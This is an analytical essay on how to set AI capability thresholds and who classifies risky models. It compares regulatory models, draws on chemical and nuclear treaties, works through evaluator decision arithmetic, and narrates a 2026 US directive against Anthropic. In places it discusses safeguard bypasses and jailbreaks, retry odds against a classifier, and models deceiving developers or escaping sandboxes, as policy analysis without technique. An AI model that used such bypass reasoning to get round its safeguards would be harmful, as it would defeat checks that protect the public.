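Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions seldom make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

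A California bill, SB 1047, is a good example of how a rule for models can go wrong. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem before answering, which meant that much of the computation took place after training.

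A legislature could instead apply the law to models with dangerous capabilities. But then a developer that investigated its models thoroughly would be more likely to fall under the law, so it would have a reason not to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry that a company may have to admit it is knowingly selling something useful to hackers if it builds the best possible hacking system from its own model.

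A developer-based rule would make it less important to define where one model ends and the next begins, because a company would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. The gap in Anthropic's policy in November, when the company had met a threshold but none of its models had, could not arise in the same way. The rule could also cover failures that no test of a model would reveal, such as letting a spy steal a training method.

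| Case | Rule for models | Rule for uses | Rule for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small but very capable model from a large company | Misses it if the trigger is training compute | Covers harmful uses | Covers it |
| A spy steals a training method | Misses it | Misses it | Can cover it |
| A model tries to deceive its developer during training | Covers it if testers notice | Misses it | Can cover it |
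| A small company's model can help with a biological weapon | Covers it if the trigger is capability | Covers harmful uses | Misses it |

The last row is the most serious problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, watching a handful of rich companies will not be enough. They say they have no very good answer beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A spending threshold also identifies which companies to regulate, but not which of their models are dangerous. Regulators would still have to decide that, though they could start collecting evidence before they had an agreed definition.

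### Why a general-purpose model has no mission

A government can give a nuclear weapon a mission because it controls the weapon until someone uses it. Only commanders can change a bomb's target, and the bomb can explode only once.

A general-purpose AI model has many users at once, and each decides what to do with it. Suppose a hospital's software engineer and a criminal give a chatbot the same code and ask whether an intruder could exploit it. The engineer wants to repair the hospital's network and the criminal wants to break into it, but the correct answer is the same for both. The developer's intention does not help to tell them apart, because the developer probably intended the model for most kinds of work that people do on a computer, including reviewing code.

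In this case, the purpose belongs to the person making the request. A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes infer it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, and that an attack is itself evidence of intent. A developer can also release the same model with different safeguards for different customers, which is perhaps the closest it can get to assigning the model a mission.

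### The chemical weapons test

Purpose can define a legal category, and the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, explains the rule in OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The treaty permits four kinds:

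- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

Chlorine shows why the negotiators did not just ban a list of substances. Industry produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 blog post on the treaty. Armies used it in the First World War, and attackers have used it again in recent years. Banning a chemical that industry uses so widely would be absurd, but a treaty that ignored it would permit attacks with one of the most widely available poisons. Under the purpose test, a cylinder of chlorine that is legal at a factory becomes illegal if its holder plans to release it in a city. The test also covers poisons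 that nobody has invented yet.

This is mission-based classification, but it does not rely only on the owner's stated mission. The treaty prohibits toxic chemicals by default, so a government that holds one needs a permitted reason, and the types and quantities must be consistent with that reason. A laboratory with a few grams of the nerve agent sarin may well be testing gas masks. If it had ten tonnes, inspectors could reject that explanation based on the quantity alone.

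The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine how closely governments and inspectors must watch each chemical. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and Schedule 3 is for those with large commercial uses. The criteria in OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) combine a chemical's toxicity with how much of it industry makes for permitted purposes. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors visit to check that the declarations are accurate and complete. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory at very short notice, and that the other government may not refuse.

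The system has limits. Chlorine is on none of the lists because there is far too much of it to inspect, and the purpose test can do little about it until someone misuses it. Governments can also favor whichever part of the treaty suits them. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasize the lists over the purpose test, including in disputes about chlorine, although the annex that contains the lists states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

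Only some of this applies to AI. Quantity is the hardest part to apply, because one copy of a model can write a single exploit or a thousand, and making another copy costs almost nothing. Type is easier to apply. A chatbot for an airline's customers has no need to write exploits, so that ability would be inconsistent with its declared purpose, and a tester could find it. But nearly every ability is consistent with the purpose of a general-purpose model.

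### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion." Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* lists the civil uses India gave, including better mining techniques and getting more oil out of reservoirs. The idea was not unusual at the time, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Indian device was also not a weapon that an aircraft or missile could deliver, but its design was a simpler version of the one used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

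The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from the spent fuel of a reactor that Canada had provided under lax safeguards, according to National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In the Indian magazine Frontline, Abraham and Ramana quote the objection that using the plutonium in any nuclear explosive would break the guarantee of peaceful use, "whatever the device was intended for." Canada cut off nearly all its nuclear assistance to India. Drawing on declassified papers, *What US thought of India's 1974 nuke test* (Krishnaswami, 2007) reports that American officials were less eager for a confrontation and that Henry Kissinger led an effort to keep the response low-key. American officials expected Pakistan to react, and by the mid-1970s intelligence reports indicated that Pakistan had an active weapons program.

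In 1997, Raja Ramanna, who had played a key role in developing the device India tested in 1974, gave up the official description of the test as peaceful. "The Pokhran test was a bomb," he told an Indian news agency, in a remark quoted at the start of Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*. He added that "a gun is a gun," whether you shoot at a person or at the ground. His remarks are fairly good evidence that the peaceful label was misleading, but the label would not have reassured Pakistan much even if every Indian official had believed it. A successful test taught India how to make a nuclear explosion, and it could use that knowledge for peaceful or military purposes.

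Governments have mostly dealt with this problem by writing rules that apply regardless of purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed, prohibits members without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive device. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to apply their 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests to individual peaceful explosions too.

A purpose test suits most toxic chemicals much better than it suits nuclear explosives. I think this is because different purposes leave different evidence with most chemicals. A gas-mask laboratory needs less sarin than a weapons plant, but the same nuclear device can be used to dig a canal or test a bomb design.

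### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so other people can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot announced one called Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by November 4. After such a release, the developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It also cannot recall the copies. Similarly, a government that gave nuclear bombs to anyone who asked could still call them tactical, but its plans would no longer determine how they were used.

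Moonshot therefore tried to reduce the model's capability before release. During development, it had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

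*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model received the source code and compiled version of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the machine. Moonshot also tested a version trained without removing the material.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
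|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without it, the upgrade from Kimi K3 would have added 57.2 points to the score, and the removal took back only about a sixth of that. The difference matters even less to an attacker with several flaws to try. If the results for two flaws are independent, the chance that the released model can exploit at least one is:

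1 − 0.19² = 96.4%

For the version without the removal, it is 1 − 0.095² = 99.1 percent, so the gap shrinks from 9.5 points to less than three.

The small effect supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Moonshot could remove material about attacks, but much of the skill seems to come from general training in code, which also makes the model useful to programmers. But the company could measure the remaining ability without knowing who would download the model. People who have the weights can also train the model further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot removed, so the figure could rise above 81 percent.

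Moonshot defended the release partly by saying that open models help organizations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. It also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," and that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out safeguards, because the proprietary models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can block requests and close accounts. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher on Moonshot's test, though that shows only that K3.1 Pro added little to an existing risk.

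China's government may soon have to decide how much the intended purpose of such models matters. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro can clearly discover vulnerabilities, but Moonshot did not build it specifically for that. Whether the restriction would apply could depend on whether "tool" means anything that can discover vulnerabilities or only something made to do so.

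### Where purpose belongs in a criterion

Purpose has a legitimate role in choosing what to test. The ability to explain a failed laboratory procedure counts as dangerous only because some people want to make biological weapons. Anthropic's biological threshold refers to what an attacker might do with a model, so the company's own good intentions do not affect whether a model crosses it.

Purpose can also justify an exception. A developer might block exploit-writing by default but allow it for a hospital's security team that can show which systems it is responsible for. The team would bear the burden of proof, as does a government that holds a toxic chemical. If the team then asked about another company's network, its requests would no longer match its stated purpose, and the developer could withdraw access. A patient criminal might still get through, but would have to keep up a convincing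 pretense.

Purpose cannot justify putting a general-purpose model in a safer class, because the developer does not choose what people use it for. Classifying models by purpose also does little to prevent harm that nobody intended, such as a model escaping from a sandbox. A rule for a closed model can take account of access controls while the developer keeps them in place, but a rule for an open-weight model has to start from what the most dangerous likely user could do with the weights, including after further training.

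## Why do evaluators with different stakes reach different verdicts?

Two evaluators can apply the same threshold to the same model and still disagree. They may interpret the threshold differently, or differ on how likely the model is to exceed it. They may also differ on which mistake would be worse, missing a dangerous model or restricting a safe one. Better tests can narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but they can't settle what a word in a policy means or how much risk is worth taking.

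Real disputes tend to mix these questions. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its AI-research threshold partly because of the policy's wording and partly because of METR's evidence, so it is hard to say what new fact would have changed either side's mind.

### What the threshold means

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six developers had settled on roughly the same biological threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with little scientific training significant help towards a biological weapon. But each policy relied on a word like "significant," "meaningful" or "material," so each developer still had to judge how much help was too much.

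The companies also chose different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic at that time used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever other research and tools were publicly available. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, so each new model might add little to it even as a novice using all those tools becomes more capable. A fixed year avoids this problem, but the baseline eventually becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum considers the right baseline an open question.

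Developers also assumed different attackers. Anthropic's 2025 wording described attackers who had funding and up to a year but started without specialist knowledge. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert be able to produce and use a weapon "reliably." A model that enabled one novice in ten to succeed might well have met Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

Few companies say which test result would mean a model had crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the 2025 versions of several frameworks and found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests. xAI did set a numerical limit, saying its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with the questions could check that. But the test measures how often a model refuses, so a very capable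 model would pass as long as its safeguards held.

### Which mistake is worse

Suppose the evaluators agree on what the threshold means, and each has to decide whether to restrict a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and *C* the loss from restricting a safe one.

An evaluator who leaves the model alone pays *L* if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. An evaluator who restricts it pays *C* if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

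*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Moving the *p* terms to one side gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the evaluator should restrict when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In a hypothetical case, a developer and an outside evaluator both think there is a 10 percent chance that a model exceeds the capability threshold. The developer would lose sales by restricting a safe model, while the outside evaluator would lose very little.

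| | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restricting a safe model (*C*) | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of missing a dangerous one (*L*) | 80 | 98 |
| Restrict if *p* is above | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost of restricting at *p* = 0.10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Expected cost of not restricting at *p* = 0.10 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Verdict | Don't restrict | Restrict |

The two evaluators will disagree whenever *p* is between 0.02 and 0.20. They already share all their evidence, so exchanging data would not resolve the disagreement. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so one evaluator can count in dollars and the other in lives.

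New evidence could still end the dispute by moving *p* out of that range. Raising it above 0.20 may be feasible if the model is dangerous. Lowering it below 0.02 is harder, because few tests can rule anything out with that much confidence.

The rule also explains why Anthropic could sensibly put safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without deciding which side of the biological threshold it was on. Suppose *p* was 0.30. With the developer's figures from the table, the cutoff is 0.20, so the safeguards are worth having. If the only adequate safeguard were to halt development for a year, *C* would rise to 240 and the cutoff to 240 / (240 + 80) = 0.75, so the same evidence would fall well short of justifying the halt.

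It is reasonable to want stronger evidence before taking a more expensive precaution. But if a developer announces only whether the model is "over the threshold," outsiders cannot tell whether the price of the safeguards influenced the answer. If the developer published its estimate of *p* separately from its decision, outsiders could weigh that estimate according to their own stakes.

Test results alone don't determine *C* and *L*. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list three value judgments behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgments.

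Regulators in some other industries already set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Setting these limits still required value judgments, but officials made them in public and before anyone knew which plane or reactor would fail the test. Koessler and colleagues would use similar numbers to help set capability thresholds for AI. They would not decide each case by the numbers, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

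### How testing changes the probability

A test shows what a model did with a particular setup, and the model may do more with a better one. Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The games have nothing to do with weapons, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has published scores for the same model under two sets of conditions.

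ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent, according to the ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a safety policy had set a threshold at 80 percent, the model would have exceeded it only with the adapted setup.

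The setup here means the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between steps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives fuller results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

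| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the effort setting alone changed the score by 45 points. Spending more money would not have made up for the weaker harness, since the best standard run cost about $26,000 and the best adapted run cost about $19,000.

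OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 7.8 percent in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after each action. Puzzled by the score, OpenAI investigated the setup and described its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that it used a standardized approach, without company-specific settings, to compare models fairly.

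Both had a point, because a standard harness is better for ranking models and an adapted one is better for finding out what a model can do. ARC Prize now reports both scores. Someone judging danger should usually care more about the higher score, since a person trying to misuse a model has no reason to stick to the standard harness.

Someone other than the developer may also build a better harness after the developer has finished testing. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 percent to 100 percent on the same benchmark. Anthropic could have tested the model honestly, got 30 percent, and badly underestimated what its customers would soon be able to do with it.

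Poor elicitation matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that before testing there is a 40 percent chance that a model is over the line. A weak test would detect a dangerous model half the time, a strong test would detect it 95 percent of the time, and neither ever gives a false alarm. If the model passes the weak test, the probability that it is dangerous anyway is:

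(0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.25

If it passes the strong test, the probability is:

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60) = 0.03

The developer in the earlier example, with a cutoff of 0.20, should restrict the model after the weak test but not after the strong one, while the outsider should restrict it after either. But the detection rates are guesses, and a developer that mistakes its weak test for a strong one will release the model. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, seismologists could at least calibrate their instruments with an explosion of known yield, but nobody has AI models known to be just over a threshold to calibrate capability tests with.

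### Two uplift studies

Uplift trials try to measure directly how much a model helps people. Two studies published in February 2026 got very different results, though both used mid-2025 models of about the same generation.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

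So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

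*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields like English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making it about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

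Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the tasks. A chatbot can answer a written question for someone, but it can't do their laboratory work. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

Verdicts also depend on the baseline an evaluator assumes. On one of the eight sets of problems in the computer study, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58 percent and those with AI scored 53 percent, so the uplift disappeared. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that test, so it is not a clean comparison. Still, an evaluator who expects attackers to find the right paper by themselves will expect less uplift from a model than one who doesn't.

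The choice of participants also affects the result. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent, while novices using AI scored 25 percent. People who were better at using the models might have come closer to the models' score. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze. However, those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers could check this.

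Both groups differed considerably from the attackers assumed in Anthropic's 2025 threshold, who would have up to a year. The laboratory participants had at most 156 hours. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

The study's pooled estimate can still show how a verdict depends on the meaning of the threshold, the evidence and the evaluator's stakes. Suppose a policy restricts any model that gives "significant" help on a typical laboratory task. The next table uses the invented cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.02 from earlier. The first probability comes from the study. The other two are approximations that assume a log-normal distribution with the study's 95 percent interval.

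| Meaning of "significant" | Probability that the models meet it | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase in success | 86% | Restrict | Restrict |
| At least twice the success rate | About 13% | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| At least three times the success rate | About 1% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

The evaluators agree with each other if "significant" means any increase, and also if it means a threefold increase. Their different stakes matter only under the definition in between. Settling the definition first could therefore avoid some arguments about stakes. But evaluators who already know the results will be tempted to choose the definition that gives the verdict they prefer.

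The studies are also relevant to *L*, because the decision rule assumes that a restriction works. In the computer study, about 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no indication that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty. If safeguards prevent only half the harm, imposing them saves half of *L*, and the developer's cutoff rises from 0.20 to 20 / (20 + 40) = 0.33. Less effective safeguards are therefore harder to justify, which is a reason to improve them or withhold the model.

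### What evaluators stand to gain

A developer has reasons to want a low rating, because a high one may delay a release or require filters that block legitimate customers and send them to a competitor. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. This is plausible given the incentives, but there seems to be no systematic evidence of how often it happens.

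Individual cases can at most suggest that an evaluator's stakes affected its verdict. Anthropic's July revision made its AI-research threshold harder to meet. One would expect that from a company trying to avoid crossing the threshold, but also from one that had found a flaw in the wording when the wording began to matter. Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway in November, but it did so in a filing for investors. The incentives there are different because a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk.

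Even honest evaluators could also bias results by investigating some scores more thoroughly than others. OpenAI investigated its low ARC-AGI-3 score because it seemed wrong, and found two settings that tripled the score. A company would have less reason to look for better settings after a surprisingly low score on a test of weapons knowledge. METR objected to a similar imbalance in how Anthropic followed up its staff survey. A good test would compare how much effort developers put into elicitation for product benchmarks and for danger tests of the same model, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

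Developers also benefit from looking capable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises scores of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the ARC-AGI-3 score falls to 62.7 percent in the benchmark's own harness. A high score on finding and using software flaws may appeal to customers. A warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and can bring the company a good deal of attention.

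Some critics suspect that large developers stress danger to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Large developers do have this incentive, since a fixed compliance cost hurts a small company more. But a company that sincerely feared its models would also ask for rules, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive. Its position on a rule that applied only to the largest developers, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would be better evidence, because support for such a rule would be hard to explain as an attempt to hurt smaller rivals.

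Outsiders have stakes too. If people will blame an evaluator for missing a danger but never for a needless restriction, its *C* is close to zero and it should want to restrict almost everything. Funders may have the opposite interest. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, helped pay for the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers chose their main outcome in advance and judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. These precautions limit how much a funder's stake can affect the result, though they don't remove the stake.

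For the largest risks, even an honest developer's cutoff is open to doubt, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would lose $5 billion by restricting a safe model. Counting only its own losses, it should restrict the model when the probability of disaster, *p*, is above 5 / (5 + 100), or about 4.8 percent. Now suppose a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion and a needless restriction would cost $20 billion, including users' losses. The public's cutoff is then 20 / (20 + 10,000), or about 0.2 percent.

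These figures are invented, but the gap doesn't depend much on them as long as the disaster would cost far more than the company could pay. An outsider who ignores users' losses would set the cutoff too low, since a hospital, for example, is worse off if it can't use a model to find flaws in its software. In principle a government should count both kinds of loss, though officials have their own interests. The US government acted on its own assessment in a June 2026 order.

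## What happened when the US government overruled a developer?

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models it had just released, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. The executive order gave the department no power to do this, so the department must have relied on another authority, probably export law.

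### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic had already chosen to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners, according to The Information. Its safety framework did not require this, because the framework has no cyber threshold.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government its own way to categorize AI models by their cyber capabilities. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and works on cybersecurity, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model." The director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement.

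The label has few formal consequences. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

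Developers classify their own models in nearly the opposite way. OpenAI publishes the wording of its cyber threshold, but its own executives decide whether a model has crossed it. Under the executive order, someone outside the company sets the threshold, but the public cannot read it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not itself define a covered frontier model. A voluntary scheme may also have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model whose main danger was help with biological weapons.

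The agencies had until August 1 to finish the tests and design the voluntary framework. The government's dispute with Anthropic began seven weeks before that deadline.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards that blocked many hacking-related requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

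The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

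Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to a small number of partners |
| June 12 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 | Still off | Government approves access for some US organizations |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted, wider access still under discussion |
| July 1 | Available again worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

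The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. On June 26 it returned to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers." The Commerce Department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). If the department had ranked the two products by what a user could do with them, Fable 5 should have returned first. The department seems to have cared more about who the users were. A few known American organizations are easier to trust than the general public, even with a more dangerous tool.

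### Two readings of one weakness

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought this was minor. On June 12 it said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. One of them was the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere.

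The government did not publicly explain its reading, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials may have worried less about the flaws described in the report than about the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards that keep those abilities from the public, and a small gap in the safeguards could be a sign of larger ones. Concern about the underlying model would also explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon report was about Fable 5.

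On this interpretation, the two sides could have agreed on every fact in the report. Anthropic asked how much an attacker would gain from this bypass, and the answer was very little. The government may have been asking how much an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed altogether. That question is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a capability threshold, which is based on the risk a model would pose without mitigation.

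Anthropic had reasonable evidence that the safeguards would not fail altogether. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Anthropic said someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments."

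That argument is strong if the government's rule was that no bypass may exist, but weaker if the rule depended on how dangerous the blocked capabilities were, because few other models had capabilities as dangerous. The government never said which rule it was applying.

Most of the evidence about the weakness comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. Its first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had written exploit code. That omission may not matter much, because many other models could write the same code, but it shows the problem with relying on one party's account.

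### What each party stood to lose

By its own count, Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had told customers that the safeguards were strong enough for general use. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It lost revenue each day its newest model was unavailable, and the recall cast doubt on its claim to be careful.

The Commerce Department had much less to lose by acting, because the harm fell mainly on Anthropic and its customers. Officials could expect blame if hackers used Fable 5 for a serious attack. But they also had some reason to restore access quickly, because the administration wants American companies to lead in AI.

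Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. This led some observers to suspect that the government had another motive and was targeting the company. Two weeks after the directive, the government restricted an OpenAI model too, which is some evidence against that suspicion. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, so the suspicion is hard to dismiss completely.

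Amazon had conflicting interests. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown cost it business, but it also develops competing models. As a Glasswing partner, it had good reason to look for weaknesses and report them. Anthropic did not explain in either post how the report reached the government, or suggest that Amazon had asked for a ban.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

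Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. As a result of the new classifier, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

A block rate of 99 percent is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

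1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are probably not independent, and Anthropic monitors for misuse. It also says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, the department had recalled a product whose protections its own experts rated highly. The experts may have reached that view only after June 12, or the officials who issued the directive may have been more worried than the experts about the remaining risk.

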